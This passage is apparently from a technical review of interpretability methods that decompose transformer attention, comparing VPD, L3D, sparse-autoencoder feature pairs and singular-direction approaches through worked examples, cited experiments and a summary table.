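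A bigger limitation is that you have to know which feature to look for. Lee and colleagues note that a feature defined by a person may not match the model's own units. In some of their toy heads, the model split one hidden property into several independent parts, so a rank of 9 could be one mechanism with nine dimensions or nine separate mechanisms. VPD doesn't need a list of features in advance, but it has a similar difficulty when it splits a higher-rank mechanism into rank-one pieces.

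### Splitting gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, a method that uses gradients to look for sets of weights that matter together. L3D compares the model's output on one text with its output on another text chosen at random. The gradient of the difference shows how changing each weight would move the two outputs closer or further apart.

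L3D learns a set of directions in weight space, called subnetworks, from which it can approximately rebuild these gradients:

$$\nabla D \approx V_{\text{out}}\, \Lambda\, V_{\text{in}}\, \nabla D$$

$V_{\text{in}}$ turns the gradient $\nabla D$ into one number per subnetwork, $\Lambda$ keeps the largest numbers and sets the others to zero, and $V_{\text{out}}$ turns the result back into a gradient. Training minimizes the difference between the original and rebuilt gradients. Chrisman and colleagues kept the largest 10 per cent of the numbers across each batch in their experiments.

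Each L3D subnetwork can include parts of several matrices, and these parts can have a rank above one. In principle this suits attention, since a single subnetwork could contain a query part and the corresponding key part. VPD groups such parts only after training. But L3D's subnetworks don't have to add up to the original weights. They describe directions in which changing the weights would affect the output, and these directions may differ from the pieces that make up the current weights.

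L3D worked well on small networks with known mechanisms. One of them had 30 inputs in groups of five that were always active together, so the expected mechanisms had rank five. L3D found subnetworks that corresponded to the groups. However, rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, so a mechanism's true rank can't be inferred from a low reconstruction error.

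Chrisman and colleagues ran their only transformer experiment on one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They call it block 7, but their settings list the matrices of block 4. They trained 100 subnetworks on 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each. The parts in each weight matrix could have rank up to 25, although a single 16-token text can't produce a gradient of rank above 16 in any one matrix.

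The reconstruction error was 40 per cent, and Chrisman and colleagues suggest that 100 subnetworks may have been too few. They found most of the subnetworks interpretable by looking at the texts each one affected most. For example, one mainly affected the word after "Once upon", and another affected the word after "Thank". They describe the language model results as primarily qualitative and the ten examples in their main text as cherry-picked. They didn't change the language model along any of these directions or examine its attention patterns, so we don't know whether the subnetworks influence where heads attend, what information the heads move, or both.

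L3D accounts for softmax and normalization only through gradients at the model's current weights, so it can miss decisive subnetworks when softmax is saturated. Chrisman and colleagues hope that using random comparison texts averages out some errors of this kind, but they recognize that the method depends on gradients predicting the effects of larger changes well.

### Pairs of activation features

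Another approach leaves the weights whole and splits the vectors that enter them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. These describe a token's vector as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by an activation $f_i$, plus an error. Substituting this sum for both tokens, and leaving out RoPE and the terms for errors and biases, gives

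$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; z_{t,s} \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i(t)\,\big(d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j\big)\, f_j(s).$$

Each term in this expansion is the product of a query-side activation, a coefficient and a key-side activation, as in the expansion for subcomponent pairs. Here, learned features replace the read vectors.

The same score can be split by the features each token contains or by the subcomponents of the weights that respond to them, and the contributions can differ. In the earlier worked example without RoPE, the querying token (1, 2) and the earlier token (3, −1) had a score of 4 before the division by $\sqrt{2}$, with contributions of 4, 4 and −4 from three subcomponent pairs. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has the features $A$ = (1, 0), $B$ = (0, 1) and $C$ = (0, −1). The querying token is then $A + 2B$ and the earlier one is $3A + C$. The feature pairs contribute 6 for $A$ with $A$,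 −2 for $A$ with $C$, 6 for $B$ with $A$, and −6 for $B$ with $C$, which also add up to 4.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. One prompt mentioned Aunt Sally and later ended with "Aunt", which the model correctly continued with "Sally". One interaction behind the relevant attention scores favored a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed this feature on the "Sally" token, only in the QK circuits of the important heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In another experiment, replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side changed the model's answer about whether a banana is yellow from "Yes" to "No".

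The method explains attention scores but not how they compete in softmax. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of other tokens, including negative contributions, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They use a linear approximation of normalization, which can misjudge the effect of removing a feature. The autoencoders also fail to capture some of the computation, which is left in their error terms. On a multiple-choice question, for example, they found that attention favored tokens with a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't trace much of how the model had computed that feature because it was in the errors.

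*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) extends the same idea by turning feature pairs into readable rules. For example, a rule might be that one feature followed by another makes a certain output feature more or less likely.

### Does the head matter as a unit?

Feature pairs explain the scores of one head at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a single head is often the wrong unit, because heads don't always correspond to single computations. They suggest that VPD may be the first method to satisfactorily decompose attention computations that involve several heads.

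Their best evidence comes from a pair of query and key subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens in the second layer. Several heads in that layer attend to recent tokens, though a conventional analysis would pick out only one "previous token head", which gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the preceding token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

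The heads involved appear to read mostly different information from those tokens. Their OV circuits read from parts of the residual stream that overlap about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model may use several heads because together they can read more than any one could, but they consider this evidence weak.

Kamath and colleagues also found computations spread over heads. To change the "Sally" prediction, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. They also calculated how much of one feature's influence on another passes through each head. A mechanism that spans many heads therefore appears in their analysis as a similar interaction repeated in each head. VPD can represent it as a single pair of subcomponents with a slice in each head.

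The case for features is mainly practical. They have already helped explain and change the behavior of a commercial model, while the language model that VPD decomposed has only 67 million parameters. Feature pairs also show directly which properties of the two tokens raised or lowered an attention score. But every pair uses the head's whole QK circuit, so the pairs don't identify a part of the weights that one could remove or edit.

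### Does low rank make the parts interpretable?

Singular values have also long been used to compress matrices so that they take less memory. Keeping the largest singular values gives the closest approximation of a given rank, measured by squared error. In the example of overlapping mechanisms, keeping only the first singular piece merges the two mechanisms completely, even though it preserves 94 per cent of the matrix's squared size and lowers the scores for the two original directions only from 1.36 to 1.28.

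More refined compression methods can account for which inputs occur and approximate the attention scores instead of the weights. They still optimize for a small total error, which doesn't require each piece to have a separate function.

Training itself can also favor low rank. Weight decay penalizes the squared entries of the query and key matrices. In a model without RoPE, many pairs of matrices give the same QK circuit, and the smallest possible penalty among them is

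$$\min\big(\lVert W_Q\rVert^2 + \lVert W_K\rVert^2\big) = 2\sum_k \sigma_k,$$

where $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the product. Once queries and keys are balanced in this way, weight decay penalizes the sum of the circuit's singular values and so tends to push small ones to zero. The same is true of the value and output matrices. With RoPE, the equation doesn't hold exactly for queries and keys because the model can't exchange weight between them as freely.

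APD deliberately uses a similar penalty to make its components simple, but it penalizes each component separately, while weight decay affects the whole circuit. The first section's example matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), has singular values of 3 and 1. If it were a QK circuit, its smallest possible weight decay penalty would be 8, whichever of the three splits one used to describe it. Weight decay can therefore produce a low-rank circuit without indicating how to divide it into mechanisms.

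The size of a direction's singular value is also an unreliable guide to its importance. In GPT-2 Small, the directions that Ahmad and colleagues selected by training masks reproduced the model's predictions substantially better than those with the largest singular values. On the toy induction task, Christensen and Smith's SPD decomposition needed fewer pieces than their greedy singular value method. A low rank limits how many independent directions there are to examine, but interpreting them still requires evidence about which inputs use them and what removing them does.

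### The methods compared

| Method | What it splits | What it optimizes | Softmax | Normalization | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | Each weight matrix | Few important pieces, with the rest removable in any combination | Runs normally with masked weights | Runs normally with masked weights | Four-layer model, 67 million parameters |
| Singular directions with masks | Each head's QK and OV circuits, and MLP matrices | Masks that keep few directions and preserve the output on one task | Runs normally with masked weights | Runs normally with masked weights | GPT-2 Small, 124 million |
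| Contrastive covariances | A head's query and key spaces | Nothing; compares averages for a chosen feature | Explains scores, then tests patterns by swapping keys | Already applied to the queries and keys | Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, 8 billion |
| L3D | Gradients with respect to the weights | Reconstruction of each gradient from few directions | Linear approximation | Linear approximation | TinyStories model, 8 million |
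| Feature pairs | The vectors of the two tokens | Sparse features that reconstruct the residual stream | Explains scores only | Linear approximation | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public |
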